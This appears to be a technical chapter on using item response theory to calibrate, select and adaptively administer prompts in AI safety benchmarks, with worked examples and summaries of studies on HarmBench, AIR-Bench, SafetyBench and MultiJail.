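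The standard error of a difficulty estimate follows from the same formula as that of an ability estimate, because each response contributes a²p(1 − p) to the information about both the prompt and the model. The table assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, that the tester already knows them, and that the discrimination is known to be 1, so real errors are larger than those shown.

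| Models | Standard error of b, average prompt (b = 0) | Standard error of b, easy prompt (b = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 77 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Difficulty estimates are therefore least certain for the easy prompts that make up most of a saturated test.

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty. Suppose that 76 of 77 models respond safely to a prompt, and the one failure comes from the least safe model. The prompt separates that model perfectly from the rest, and a steeper curve always fits a perfect separation better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If the failure had come from a model of average safety, the estimate would have been low. The estimate therefore depends on a single response, which might change on a second run.

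Very low discriminations can also make difficulty estimates extreme. Many programs estimate a slope a (the discrimination) and an intercept d, then calculate difficulty as b = −d/a. With an intercept of −0.5, a slope of 0.10 gives a difficulty of 5, while a slope of 0.05 gives a difficulty of 10. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single item with very low discrimination can dominate the average difficulty of a subject in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A tester who sorts prompts by fitted difficulty should check the discriminations first, because the "hardest" prompts may have almost nothing to do with safety.

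The standard remedy is to use priors for the item parameters as well as for the abilities. Spagliardi and colleagues used a prior that puts 95% of discriminations between about 0.14 and 7.1, and another that pulls difficulties toward zero. A prior has little effect on the estimate for a prompt that many models pass and many fail, but it largely determines the estimate for a prompt that only one model fails. An extreme difficulty estimate for such a prompt may therefore reflect the program's default settings more than the prompt.

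To measure how much their priors helped, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models at random into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. They then took the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second, averaging over ten splits.

| Test set | Discrimination kept, no priors | Discrimination kept, with priors |
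|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Information depends on the square of discrimination, so it falls faster than discrimination does. If every item kept 28% of its fitted discrimination, the 25 items would provide about 8% of the expected information at the same p. At 68%, they would provide 46%, and the true standard error would be about one and a half times the one the tester calculated. A fit to the whole group should be more stable, since each half had only half the models. Part of the improvement comes from the priors making the first set of estimates less extreme, so the improvement doesn't show that the program found better items.

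### Selecting lucky estimates

Even an unbiased method would produce some of this shrinkage. If 500 prompts all had a true discrimination of exactly 1, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.5, the 25 highest estimates would average about 2. Those prompts would rank highest only because their errors were large and positive, and on a new group of models they would fall back to about 1. With 5,000 such prompts, the top 25 would average about 2.4, so a larger pool makes the exaggeration worse, even though it may also contain more good prompts.

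Psychometricians have studied this problem in adaptive tests for people. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, describe adaptive testing as choosing the best subset from many candidates, which is likely to capitalize on estimation error. They propose cross-validation as a remedy. For a safety test, the simplest version is to choose the prompts with one half of the models, estimate their discriminations again with the other half, and use the new estimates to predict how precise the test will be.

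A tester with only a few dozen models may do better to leave discrimination out of the calculation. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, compared several versions of item response theory on data from 172 models, and the richer versions predicted responses no better than the Rasch model. They think this is likely because they had too few models. The choice hardly matters for ranking models. Zhang and colleagues preferred the two-parameter model for their data, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.977 with those from a Rasch-type fit. The choice matters more for selecting prompts, because discrimination separates a good prompt from a merely ambiguous one. With few models, it seems reasonable to discard the prompts whose discrimination is close to zero and ignore the exact order of the rest.

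### Testing the methods on simulated data

With real models, nobody knows the true difficulties, so there is nothing to compare the estimates with. In a simulation, the researchers set the true values themselves. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated responses under 18,000 conditions. They used three item response models and compared four ways of fitting them:

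- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of abilities while it searches for the best item parameters.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws a long series of plausible parameter values.
- Variational inference replaces the exact probability distribution of the parameters with a simpler one that is faster to compute.
- The neural estimator, which Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, has separate branches for models and items.

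The classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones can handle them, but may give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a normal distribution. Jiang and colleagues stress that AI data often has both problems, with abilities that can be skewed or clustered.

This is a serious concern for some of the safety calibrations. Spagliardi and colleagues used variational inference on all their sets, including SafetyBench with its 29 models. On Anthropic Red Team, most of the scores are close to the maximum, far from a normal distribution. The problem may help explain why random selection eventually outperformed selection by fitted parameters on SafetyBench. Spagliardi and colleagues checked that the fitted models reproduced each item's average safety score, and the typical error was at most 0.04. But they used the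 same data for the fit and the check, and a model can reproduce an item's average even when its discrimination estimate is badly wrong.

The number of models in a study can also be misleading, because some of them may be closely related. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues used 61 configurations of 16 base models. The abilities of two configurations of the same model differed by 0.044 on average, about a tenth of the difference between separate models with similar attack success rates. Configurations of one model probably also tend to fail the same prompts, so 61 configurations may be little more useful than 16 models for predicting how a new model will respond.

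Before paying for any responses, a tester can run a small simulation by inventing plausible abilities and item parameters, generating a response table of the planned size, fitting the item response model to it, and comparing the estimates with the invented values. CRAN's *Package {irtsim}*, an add-on for the statistics language R, summarizes such simulations with the bias, the root mean squared error and the coverage, the share of confidence intervals that contain the true value. If 95% intervals contain the true discrimination only 70% of the time, the plan needs more AI models or a simpler item response model. The invented abilities should bunch near the ceiling as much as the real ones do, or the results will be too optimistic.

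### Predicting difficulty from the wording

Calibrating 10,000 new prompts on 100 models takes a million responses, and a judge has to score each one. Truong and colleagues tried to avoid this work by predicting difficulty from the text. They used 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, which mostly test general abilities but include AIR-Bench. The language model Llama-3-8B converted each question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converted those numbers into a difficulty. They fitted the formula directly to the models' responses, so they didn't have to estimate each question's difficulty first.

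The predicted difficulties accounted for responses, including ones the researchers had held back, about as well as individually estimated difficulties did. The researchers also trained a language model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. The difficulties that the formula predicted for these questions missed their targets by only 0.12 to 0.15 on average, but the language model had been trained to fit the formula, so any error in the formula would carry over to the questions.

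Truong and colleagues also generated two sets of 1,000 questions in the style of AIR-Bench and tested them on 35 real models. For the eight models they left out of the calibration, abilities on the generated questions correlated at 0.81 with abilities on the originals. This is encouraging for the sets as a whole, but the correlation can be high even if many individual questions miss their target difficulty.

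The difficulty of safety prompts may be especially hard to predict from their text because the same change in wording can affect models in opposite ways. This happened when Anthropic gave harmless questions an academic framing. Text-based prediction is most useful for picking out promising prompts from a large pool, which can then be tested by collecting real responses from models.

### When the same prompt has different difficulties

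Translation offers a good way to study how difficulty varies, because the request is supposed to stay the same. Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. Ten responses from each of 61 model configurations came to about 1.9 million in all. Their multi-group version of the two-parameter model adds three terms for language:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

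Here θ is the model's ability in English and b is the prompt's difficulty in English. The term δ adjusts the model's ability in the other language, γ is the extra difficulty of that language across all prompts, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in that language. All three are zero in English. Psychometricians call an effect like τ differential item functioning, meaning that a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

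τ is typically large enough to matter. Its median absolute value was 0.46, and the average discrimination was 2.72. For a prompt with those values, a model with a 50% chance of a safe response in English would have a 22% chance in the other language, if τ makes the prompt harder and the other language terms are zero. A set of prompts chosen near the threshold in English may therefore not be near it in Swahili.

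The data alone can't separate γ from τ. Raising γ for one language by half a unit and lowering every τ in that language by the same amount would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held their τ values close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a prior that shrinks most values of τ toward zero but lets a few stay large.

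In simulated data where a quarter of the prompts differed in difficulty across languages, in a pattern like that of the real data, about 9% of the chosen anchors were bad. The share rose to 27% when half of the prompts differed. In the worst case, where that half all became harder, 60% of the anchors were bad, which is worse than choosing at random. The method therefore depends on most prompts being stable, or on the changes roughly canceling out. The results also depend on the reference language. When another language replaces English, only about 55 of the 100 prompts with the highest τ stay on that list, on average.

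Some of the differences came from faults in the test. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with extreme τ, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming a car. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. A separate check found that 45 of the 315 original prompts were harmless or mostly harmless, although MultiJail treats every prompt as a harmful request. A tester should read any prompt with an unusual difficulty estimate before adding it to a test.

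The prompt's language also changed which models looked safe. English was the *least* safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 versions of Grok, whose attack success rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A single difficulty adjustment for each language can't account for this, because other models had the opposite pattern.

The extra terms improved predictions when the model family was already in the data. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe response had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen unsafe one. For responses held back at random, the AUC was 0.940 with τ and 0.888 without it. When they left out a whole family of models, the full model scored 0.834, lower than the 0.863 they got by looking up how often other models had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.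 For a new developer's model, a plain average of other models' results may be the better starting point until the tester has some responses from the new model.

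## Selecting a fixed set of prompts

Once testers have estimated each prompt's difficulty and discrimination, they can select a short set and give it to every model. A fixed set is easy to share, and anyone can compare the scores directly, which is harder when each model gets different prompts. Selecting one takes five steps:

1. State the range of ability that the test must resolve.
2. Set a quota of prompts for each harm category.
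3. Draw the target information curve, which shows how much information the test needs at each ability in that range.
4. Pick prompts that reach the target within the quotas.
5. Check the set on models that played no part in choosing it.

### Setting the range, the quotas and the target

The range of abilities that the prompts must measure precisely depends on the purpose of the test. Comparing two versions of one model requires precision only near their abilities, while a public leaderboard requires it over a much wider range.

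Quotas matter because selecting prompts by information alone could fill most of the set with one subject, such as copyright, if those prompts happen to discriminate best. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), recommends writing a test specification before collecting any prompts. The specification lists the categories of attack, the minimum number of prompts in each, the spread of difficulties within each, and the scoring rules. The minimums keep the test from skipping a category, and the spread of difficulties lets each category distinguish among strong models as well as among weak ones. The chapter also recommends including benign prompts.

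*Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* (2026) turns this kind of specification into a grid, with a quota for each combination of category and difficulty band. A set with eight harm categories, three difficulty bands and five prompts per combination would have 120 prompts.

The consortium MLCommons used quotas for its jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a model's safety drops when someone disguises a harmful request. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had to choose 24 plain requests for each of 11 hazard categories from a pool of about 12,000. They ran the pool on 12 models and dropped every prompt that drew fewer than two unsafe responses. From the rest, they kept the 75 in each category with the most safe responses. Two reviewers picked the final 24, favoring short, clear requests that would suit many kinds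 of attack.

The top-ranked prompts could have at most 10 safe responses out of 12. A prompt with 10 gives only 56% of the information it would give if safe and unsafe responses were equally likely. Easy prompts still make sense here because the attacks make them harder. Across the benchmark's eight models, the attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%.

A quota of 24 prompts per hazard category is enough to cover the category but too small to measure a model's safety in it precisely. If a model responds safely 89% of the time, 24 prompts give a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. Disguising each request in 11 ways produces more responses but no new requests. Maple and colleagues don't publish each model's results by hazard category, partly because each category has so few requests.

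The target curve relies on the fact that information adds up over prompts. For a whole set, the test information and the standard error are:

I(θ) = Σ aⱼ² pⱼ(θ)(1 − pⱼ(θ))

SE(θ) = 1 / √I(θ)

Here j runs over the prompts in the set, and pⱼ(θ) is the chance that a model with ability θ responds safely to prompt j. To reach a standard error of SE, a tester needs information of 1/SE². A standard error of 0.3 requires information of 11.1, and halving the error to 0.15 requires four times as much.

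How widely to spread the prompts' difficulties depends on their discrimination. Suppose the standard error should be at most 0.3 for every ability from 1 to 3. If the discrimination is 1.5, a tester can meet this target with 34 prompts, all at difficulty 2, and spreading them out would barely reduce the number needed. If the discrimination is 3, the tester would need 28 prompts at difficulty 2, because they would give little information at the ends of the range. But 15 prompts are enough if the tester puts five at each of the difficulties 1, 2 and 3.

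*Stochastic Constrained Test Assembly for AI-Enabled Assessment Systems* maximizes average information over a standard normal distribution of abilities instead of using a target curve. That would be a poor choice for a saturated safety test, where most models have abilities far above zero.

### Three rules for picking prompts

Spagliardi and colleagues compared three ways to pick prompts using item response theory:

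- **Total information.** Add up each prompt's information over all the calibration models, and take the prompts with the highest totals.
- **Greedy reduction of standard error.** Start with an empty set and keep adding the prompt that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors, given the prompts already in the set.
- **Greedy reduction across difficulty quartiles.** Sort the prompts into four equal groups by difficulty, and apply the greedy rule to each group in turn.

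A small invented example shows how the rules differ. The tester has six prompts and can keep three. The three models have abilities of −2, 1 and 2.

| Prompt | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Information at θ = −2 | At θ = 1 | At θ = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.59 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 0.41 |
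| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.420 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.004 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.420 | 1.000 | 1.42 |

Six prompts are too few to split into quartiles, so here the third rule uses three bands of two prompts, starting with the easiest. The last row gives the best of all 20 possible sets.

| Rule | Prompts, in order of choice | SE at θ = −2 | SE at θ = 1 | SE at θ = 2 | Sum |
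|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total information | 5, 4, 6 | 8.21 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 9.55 |
| Greedy | 3, 5, 1 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 3.27 |
| Greedy, by difficulty band | 2, 4, 5 | 2.18 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 3.80 |
| Best possible set | 1, 4, 5 | 1.32 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 2.97 |

The total-information rule picks the three sharp, difficult prompts. They measure the two safer models well, but the weakest model almost always fails them, so the standard error of its estimate is very large. The rule can't correct this because it scores each prompt without accounting for what the others already cover. The greedy rule gives up some precision on the safer models but produces a usable estimate for all three models.

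Neither greedy version finds the best set. If the first prompt gives almost no information about a model, that model's standard error is huge, so the greedy rule starts with prompt 3, a mediocre prompt that gives a little information about every model. It never removes a prompt later. Adding 1 to each model's information fixes the problem in this example, and the greedy rule then picks prompts 5, 4 and 1. Spagliardi and colleagues add this 1 when they estimate abilities but not when they select prompts. A poor first choice matters much less in a set of a hundred prompts.

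All three rules also count near-duplicates at full value, so three rewordings of one request look like three independent pieces of evidence. One remedy is to choose questions that help predict the full score and overlap as little as possible with one another, as Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) do in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. Their method is also more likely than its competitors to choose the same questions when the training data changes. In a set of a hundred prompts, a person could catch most duplicates just by reading them.

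### How the selected sets did on new models

The tester should compare the selected set with random sets of the same size and quotas, using models that were not used in calibration or selection. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drew 100 random sets at each size, with the same number of prompts from each benchmark as in their selected sets, and used the same procedure to predict full scores. They made a fixed 25-prompt test for each of the three traits they had found in their eight benchmarks: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and contextual harm.

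| Trait | Typical error, selected prompts | Typical error, random prompts | Random prompts needed to match | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | about 44 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | about 34 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | about 27 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The fourth column is a rough calculation that assumes the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. By that measure, selection saved about 19 prompts for refusal strictness and only two for contextual harm.

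It isn't clear why selection helped so little with contextual harm. One possible reason is that the trait is measured with AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and the models' abilities on the two correlate at only 0.58, so a prompt that predicts one score well may predict the other poorly. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which make up much of the refusal trait, correlate at 0.89. But this can't be the whole explanation, because selection helped with truthfulness even though its two sets correlate at only 0.52.

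Spagliardi and colleagues measured how well each short set reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. The table shows the average rank correlations and the coefficient of variation of the discriminations (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

| Test set | Variation in discrimination | Prompts selected | Total information | Greedy | Greedy by quartile | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
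| WMDP-Bio | 0.97 | 78 of 1,273 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | 68 of 11,435 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | over 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | 38 of 5,694 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | 51 of 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | 17 of 400 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
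| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | 20 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The greedy rule clearly beat random selection on AIR-Bench, Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests. The total-information rule was the weakest of the three methods overall, and on Anthropic Red Team it did much worse than random selection. This is probably because, as in the invented example, the prompts with the highest totals all suit the same models and leave the rest almost unmeasured.

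On HarmBench, random prompts did as well as the greedy rule, likely because the models' scores are so spread out that almost any 17 prompts will put the models in roughly the right order. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest instead that the models vary little on this benchmark, which makes it easy to compress, but that seems doubtful given the spread in scores.

On SafetyBench, random selection did much better than the greedy rule when the sets were large. A random sample's score approaches the full score as the sample grows, and with 3,000 of the 11,435 prompts, the standard error is at most 0.8 percentage points. The greedy rule favors prompts of a particular kind and relies on discriminations estimated from only 19 models, so adding more prompts doesn't remove the bias. Spreading its choices across difficulty quartiles raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.91, which suggests that the problem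 was partly too narrow a range of difficulty. Selection still helped in very small sets. With 19 prompts, the methods based on item response theory reached a correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random prompts.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that selection helps more when prompts vary more in discrimination. If a few prompts discriminate much better than the rest, a small random sample will usually miss them. A larger sample will include some by chance, while the greedy rule runs out of such prompts to add. This fits AIR-Bench, where random selection caught up at about 50 prompts. But SimpleSafetyTests, which has the least variation, gained as much from the greedy rule as AIR-Bench did (0.15), and WMDP-Bio, which has the most, gained nothing at the size shown. The two sets with the most variation also had the fewest models, so some of their variation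 may be estimation error. Variation in discrimination is easy to calculate after calibration, but a trial on held-out models is much better evidence of whether selection will help.

Spagliardi and colleagues adapted a method called DISCO into a simpler rule, which picks the prompts on which the calibration models split most evenly between safe and unsafe responses. It needs no fitted difficulties or discriminations. At the smaller sizes in the table, it beat the greedy rule on Anthropic Red Team (0.91 against 0.87) and SimpleSafetyTests (0.92 against 0.90), tied with it on HarmBench, and lost to it on AIR-Bench (0.83 against 0.88) and WMDP-Bio (0.81 against 0.85). It may be a sensible first choice for a tester with only a few dozen models.

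### Why random sets are hard to beat

Random selection also does well outside safety tests. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on 70 benchmarks of text, image and agent tasks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from random sets with 10% of the items differed from the full scores by 3.17 percentage points on average, compared with 3.26 for TinyBenchmarks, a well-known method based on item response theory.

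The weakness of random selection is that an occasional draw is much worse than the average. Models tend to fail the same items, so a sample that happens to be too easy raises nearly every score at once. Ling and colleagues derive the typical size of this shared error:

s = σ √[(N − k) / (k(N − 1))] × √[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

Here k is the number of items drawn from a benchmark of N items, M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's item scores, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' item scores. Adding models shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/M. For example, with 50 items out of 1,000, σ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.4, the shared error stays at about 3.5 percentage points no matter how many models the tester runs.

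To avoid the bad draws, Ling and colleagues propose BestRand. The tester runs a few cheap models on a large pool of items, draws many random sets from the pool, and keeps the set on which those models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. This reduced the average error on the text benchmarks from 3.17 to 2.67 percentage points. BestRand is more useful for comparing one model's score with a fixed pass mark than for comparing two models on the same set, because a shared error mostly cancels in the second case.

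Ling and colleagues also checked their method on models with different score ranges, from different families and from later dates. These are good checks for a safety set too, because a random split often puts closely related models on both sides.

### What it means to reproduce the full benchmark

Nearly all of these results assume that the full benchmark's scores are correct, so a short set is chosen to reproduce any errors in them too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a short test can show that fewer items reproduce the benchmark, but not that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

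Selection can make the effect of faulty prompts worse. Stanford AIMS Lab cites a published prompt, labeled harmful by its authors, that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. If cautious models refuse it and the others answer it, the prompt separates the models sharply, so a rule based on information may choose it over valid prompts. Someone should therefore read every selected prompt, including those with ordinary difficulty estimates.

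An average of several benchmarks may also be easy to reproduce without being a good measure of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering. They found that 25 prompts, chosen model by model, reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that refusing always raised the average, the correlation rose to 0.96. But the reversed average measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Testers who care about over-refusal should select and report the benign prompts separately, even though a single combined score would be easier to reproduce.

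Rank correlation is a lenient standard. Among ten models, it is still 0.90 when four are each two places away from their correct rank. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, propose a stricter measure, which is the smallest score difference on the full benchmark at which the short version orders two models correctly at least 80% of the time. They tested it on several general benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. When two models were 2 percentage points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method ordered them correctly more than 65% of the time with 10 questions. With 500 questions, several methods, including random selection, did so more than 90% of the time.

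The measure is most informative for models of similar strength. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models of the same size and found that 25-question sets were unlikely to preserve the order of 51% of the pairs. With about 250 questions, random selection was competitive with the other methods. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model should therefore check how small a difference the short set can detect, and give little weight to its rank correlation over a wide range of models.

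A better check compares the short set with evidence from outside the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues did this for general ability, using rankings based on human preferences as the standard. Among the stronger models, the ranking from all 41,871 questions in 11 benchmarks matched the preference-based order on 13 of 21 pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.24). The ranking from the 1,000 questions with the most Fisher information matched it on 20 of 21 pairs (0.90). The full and short sets must therefore disagree on at least seven pairs, so the short set would have seemed to fail the usual test of reproducing the full benchmark's ranking, even though it matched human preferences better.

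Choosing the 1,000 questions with the highest discrimination worked much less well, with an agreement of 0.38. Those questions separated weak models from strong ones, but the strong models scored almost the same on them. The study was small, and Zhou and colleagues selected questions using results from the same models they then ranked. For a refusal test, human grades of the models' responses to real users' requests could provide a similar outside standard.

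## Choosing the next prompt from the answers so far

A fixed set has to suit every model that takes it, so any given model will find some of its prompts too easy or too hard to be informative. Computerized adaptive testing chooses each prompt after scoring the previous response. A program runs this loop:

1. Start with an estimate of the model's ability, usually zero.
2. Calculate how much information each unused prompt would give at the current estimate, and pick the prompt with the most.
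3. Send that prompt to the model and score the response as 1 or 0.
4. Update the ability estimate and its standard error.
5. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The difficulties and discriminations come from an earlier calibration and stay fixed during the test. Only the ability estimate changes.

### Three steps with five prompts

Suppose the tester uses a standard normal prior for ability (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Spagliardi and colleagues use the most probable ability given the prior and the responses so far. This estimate satisfies

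θ̂ = Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − pⱼ(θ̂))

The right-hand side is the sum of the individual responses' pulls on the estimate. The prior pulls the estimate back toward zero with a force equal to θ̂, and the estimate is the value at which the two balance. Because θ̂ is on both sides, the program starts with a guess and corrects it until the two sides agree. The standard error is 1/√(1 + total information), as before.

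In this invented bank of five prompts, the last three columns give each unused prompt's information at the estimate the program has reached.

| Prompt | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Step 1, at θ̂ = 0 | Step 2, at θ̂ = 0.49 | Step 3, at θ̂ = 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | **0.56** | used | used |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | **0.78** | used |
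| E | 2 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.18 | **0.50** |

The model responds safely to C and D but not to E:

| Step | Prompt | Response | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | C | safe | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | D | safe | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| 3 | E | unsafe | 1.01 | 0.60 |

The unsafe response to E barely changes the estimate, because the model had only about a 15% chance of responding safely. A safe response would have raised the estimate to 1.74. If the tester had used the three easiest prompts instead, the standard error for a model of this ability would have been about 0.83. The bank now has no useful prompts left, because giving the model both A and B would only reduce the standard error from 0.60 to 0.59.

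The prior keeps the early estimates stable, but it also pulls the estimates for very safe models toward the middle. When the total information from the responses is 10, the estimate is on average about ten-elevenths of the true ability, so a model with an ability of 4 is estimated at about 3.6. That bias is larger than the standard error of 0.30. For a saturated test, it is better to center the prior on the abilities of similar models, or to use a much wider prior, as Balkır and colleagues do.

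### From training runs to safety tests

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the version of this method that safety researchers later adopted. Hofmann and colleagues wanted to track language models during pretraining, when a model goes from near-random guessing to competence, so no single set of questions suits it throughout. They calibrated six general benchmarks on 102 models, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 training checkpoints each.

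The table compares their method, Fluid Benchmarking, with choosing questions at random. "Rank error" is how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same skill. "Fluctuation" is how much a model's score varies from one point in training to the next.

| Measure | Questions | Random, scored by percent correct | Random, scored by ability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
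| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 10 questions, more than half of the reduction in rank error came from scoring by ability, which also works with random questions. With 500 questions, adaptive selection no longer improved the ranks, but it still halved the fluctuation. Adaptive selection may therefore be most useful for tracking one model across successive versions.

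Hofmann's team also found that adaptive selection nearly always avoided mislabeled questions. Sets of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabeled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets. Safety tests may not get the same benefit. A wrong answer key tends to lower a question's discrimination, but a harmless prompt mislabeled as harmful, like the one about dating apps, can have high discrimination.

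Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to their six safety sets. The table shows how well this method, the greedy fixed sets, and random sets of the same size reproduced the full ranking of ten held-out models.

| Test set | Prompts per model | Adaptive | Greedy fixed set | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
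| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP-Bio | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On the first three sets, most of the gain over random selection comes from leaving out uninformative prompts, which a fixed set can also do. Tailoring the prompts to each model adds 0.01 to 0.04. Except on SafetyBench, the comparison uses the number of prompts at which the adaptive method first reached 0.90, which slightly favors that method. With 38 prompts on AIR-Bench, its lead over random selection fell to 0.01.

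SafetyBench is the benchmark where adaptive selection clearly failed. Random prompts reached 0.97 even when the researchers scored them with the same fitted difficulties and discriminations, so those parameters were good enough for scoring. Using them to choose prompts caused the failure, probably because many of the highest discriminations were overestimated by chance. The chosen prompts may also come mostly from a few of the benchmark's seven safety categories.

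Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the error in predicting each model's full score. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptive prompts gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 prompts, the advantage was 4% to 21%, and by 50 prompts random selection matched or beat the adaptive method on five of the eight benchmarks. The adaptive method kept its advantage longer when predicting the average score across all eight, with the OR-Bench-Hard scores reversed. For that average, 25 adaptive prompts did as well as about 55 random ones, and the two methods converged only after 100 prompts. This is likely because the combined pool is much larger, so the adaptive method takes longer to run out of good prompts.

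### Why the advantage fades

Like the greedy rule, an adaptive test soon runs out of highly discriminating prompts. This explains why random selection catches up with the adaptive test, but not why it sometimes does better.

The adaptive method predicts the full score from an ability estimate. Part of the error in that prediction doesn't shrink with more prompts, because the model may not follow the fitted curves or the curves may be wrong. An estimate from a random sample doesn't rely on the curves, so its error keeps shrinking as prompts are added.

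For example, suppose the typical error of a random set of k prompts is 0.40/√k, and that adaptive selection halves the sampling variance but adds a constant error of 0.04.

| Prompts | Random error | Adaptive error | Adaptive compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.126 | 0.098 | 23% lower |
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 13% lower |
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.057 | equal |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 22% higher |

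These invented numbers follow roughly the same pattern as the results on the individual benchmarks. A constant error would mostly cancel out when a developer compares two versions of one model, which may be why Hofmann's team still saw less fluctuation with 500 questions.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of prompts. The alternative is to stop when the estimate reaches a chosen standard error, so that every model is measured with about the same precision. A standard error of 0.3 requires 11.1 units of information, of which a standard normal prior supplies 1. When Hofmann and colleagues used a precision-based rule on one benchmark, the same model needed about 20 questions early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

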